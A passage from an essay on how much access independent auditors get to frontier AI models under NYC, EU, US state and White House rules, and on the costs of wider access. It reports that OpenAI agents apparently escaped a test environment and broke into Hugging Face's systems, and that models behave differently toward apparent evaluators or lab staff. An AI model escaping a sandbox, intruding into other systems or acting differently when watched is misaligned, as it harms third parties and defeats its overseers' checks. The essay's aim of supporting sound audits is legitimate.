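| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Applies from August 2026 | Queries and source code, possibly weights | Estimating averages, finding failures, perhaps more |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Queries, including to versions with few safeguards | Estimating averages, finding failures |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published company documents | Some help in learning why |
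| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Set by the law's own access rules | Checking a company's safety practices |
| White House accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | Not specified | Checking a company's controls |
| Embedded evaluators | Offered in September 2026 | Similar to that of internal risk teams | In principle all six, if computing time allows |

### Hiring tools in New York City

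New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool without a bias audit and certain notices, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law firm Seyfarth says that an employer who uses test data instead of historical data for the audit must explain why and describe where the data came from.

The rule's text, in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, defines test data as "data used to conduct a bias audit that is not historical data". This definition could include pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which would be membership queries. But the audit only has to report impact ratios, where each group's selection rate is divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Selection rates are averages, so an auditor can compute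 these ratios from records.

Estimating these ratios precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men in a sample of 4,600 records from each group, enough to measure each rate to within 0.02. The measured ratio is 0.80, but the true ratio could be between 0.73 and 0.88. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and even this sample can't show whether the true ratio is below that threshold. The 2023 rules set no minimum sample size, and they let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

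Enforcement has been a bigger problem than access. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WLF (2026), a legal commentary from August, still cited those gaps.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

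Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge its compliance with the Act, or when it needs to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and fine a company that refuses. Under the Act's timetable, this power applies from 2 August 2026.

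An API allows membership queries. Source code without the weights adds little information about f, since it mostly describes what Cen and Alur call the model skeleton. So it matters a lot whether "further appropriate technical means" includes the weights. The phrase seems broad enough to include them, but a company could dispute this because the phrase doesn't mention weights, whereas the Act's rules for some high-risk systems do mention a trained model's "relevant parameters".

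The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They also agree to give evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards, including any reasoning the model writes out. Companies can provide all of this access through an API.

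This is mostly black-box access, but the version with few safeguards is valuable because it lets an evaluator test the model separately from its filters.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company can comply by reporting that it involved none. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Independent auditors can use the published plans to decide what to examine, but the law gives them no right to query a model.

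Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law also has rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also adopt a safety framework and update it yearly, so auditors can check whether a company follows its framework. Query learning theory is of little help with that check, because it concerns the company's conduct more than the function f.

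Other new state laws deal with who may audit AI systems. California's AB 1405 sets up a registry and bans unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits, and SB 813 starts a process for writing standards. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of licensing. Such laws may keep out incompetent auditors, but a licensed auditor who can't query the model can't estimate its failure rate.

### The White House accord

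Federal arrangements are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as Newsday reported. In August the administration decided not to publish the details, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much access the government gets.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord "creates no new regulatory requirements" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally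 binding" accord on super intelligence*).

On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring a model's safety is a much larger job than checking a company's controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

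The narrower job is at least well defined, because a monitoring system is also a function that takes a record of what a model did and either raises an alarm or doesn't. An auditor could feed it 300 records of known misbehaviour. If it catches all 300, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such records. This test requires query access to the monitor but not to the model. However, the result covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the auditor thought to include.

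Companies could also meet the commitment with a much weaker audit, because the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Avani Desai (2026) raises this objection in *Schellman CEO*. She heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and so would benefit from stricter rules. A favourable report would mean little if the auditor had helped design the controls or agreed to leave the main risks out of scope.

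### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar offer.

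The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, set out its conditions in a letter on 18 September. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), it asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor
- access to the board
- freedom to publish
- protection from retaliation
- evaluators with different perspectives and specialities at each company

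If internal assessors can use the weights, these terms would provide both white-box and outside-the-box access. An embedded evaluator could also check which model the company serves, which outsiders can only infer from the model's replies or from cryptographic proofs. But neither the offers nor the letter is a binding agreement.

Some experts think the arrangement could make evaluators less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators will become friends with the staff they have to criticise. He also thinks documents are useless without people to explain them. I think both of Chiodo's worries are reasonable, but they are hard to address together, because the staff who can explain the documents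 are the ones an evaluator might befriend.

Models may also detect an evaluator. In August the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to apparent AI lab employees. An evaluator with an employee's account may therefore be measuring how the model responds to employees. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Learning theory supports both positions, because a random sample measures how often failures occur in use, while chosen queries can find failures that haven't occurred yet.

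### The Hugging Face inquiry

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products, as Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Companies that share more usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These companies can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Earlier in 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the breach, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

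That comes to 18 working days for seven questions. Such an inquiry can reconstruct what happened, but without queries the researchers couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed to see what had caused the behaviour, or estimate how often the model would do it again. SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, because its mandatory reports cover only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

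### The case against wider access

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A competitor who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and records of use contain users' private conversations. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even API access to extract training data, copy models' abilities and get around safeguards.

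Each of these risks concerns a different kind of access. The risk of theft is a reason not to give auditors a copy of the weights, but it isn't a reason to stop them from using the model on the company's own computers. The Hugging Face researchers were already in OpenAI's offices, so the risk of theft alone doesn't explain why they couldn't query the main model. Privacy is mostly a reason not to share records. But auditors need a sample of real use to estimate how often a model fails in practice, and they can't get one from the weights.

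Brundage and colleagues propose secure rooms, where part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. For material too sensitive to show anyone, they suggest that an AI system could summarise it. This is a weaker solution because the auditor would have to trust the summary. The public could get a redacted report while the board, and in some cases regulators, got the full one.

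Another option, which Casper and colleagues support, is a remote interface that lets auditors run white-box tests without receiving the weights. A model with 400 billion two-byte parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. If the interface returned at most one gigabyte a day, copying the weights through it would take more than two years. One layer's activations for a single token might take up 20 kilobytes, so an auditor could still collect 50,000 sets a day. But the limit wouldn't stop somebody from training an imitation on the answers, and the company would still control what the interface returned. Zero-knowledge proofs could help with the second problem, but they require a lot of computation.

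Staffing and cost are harder objections to answer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and these experts are scarce. Desai warns that if audits are too expensive, smaller developers won't be able to take part. Brundage and colleagues respond with four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

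Extra access is also of little use to an auditor who lacks the resources to use it. Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that rules should set access, data and computing power together, and that auditors and companies could trade one for another. For example, a company that won't reveal a model's internals might offer more queries instead.

Whether that is a fair trade depends on the audit goal. An auditor estimating an average loses little by accepting it. For the filter with one secret combination, no feasible number of queries can replace the weights. A rule could avoid bad trades by stating the goal first and basing the resources on it. If a regulator wants 95% confidence that a chatbot fails on fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary requests, the rule should provide for about 300,000 randomly sampled real requests, the computing power to run them and a way to judge the replies, none of which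 a right to "appropriate access" guarantees.
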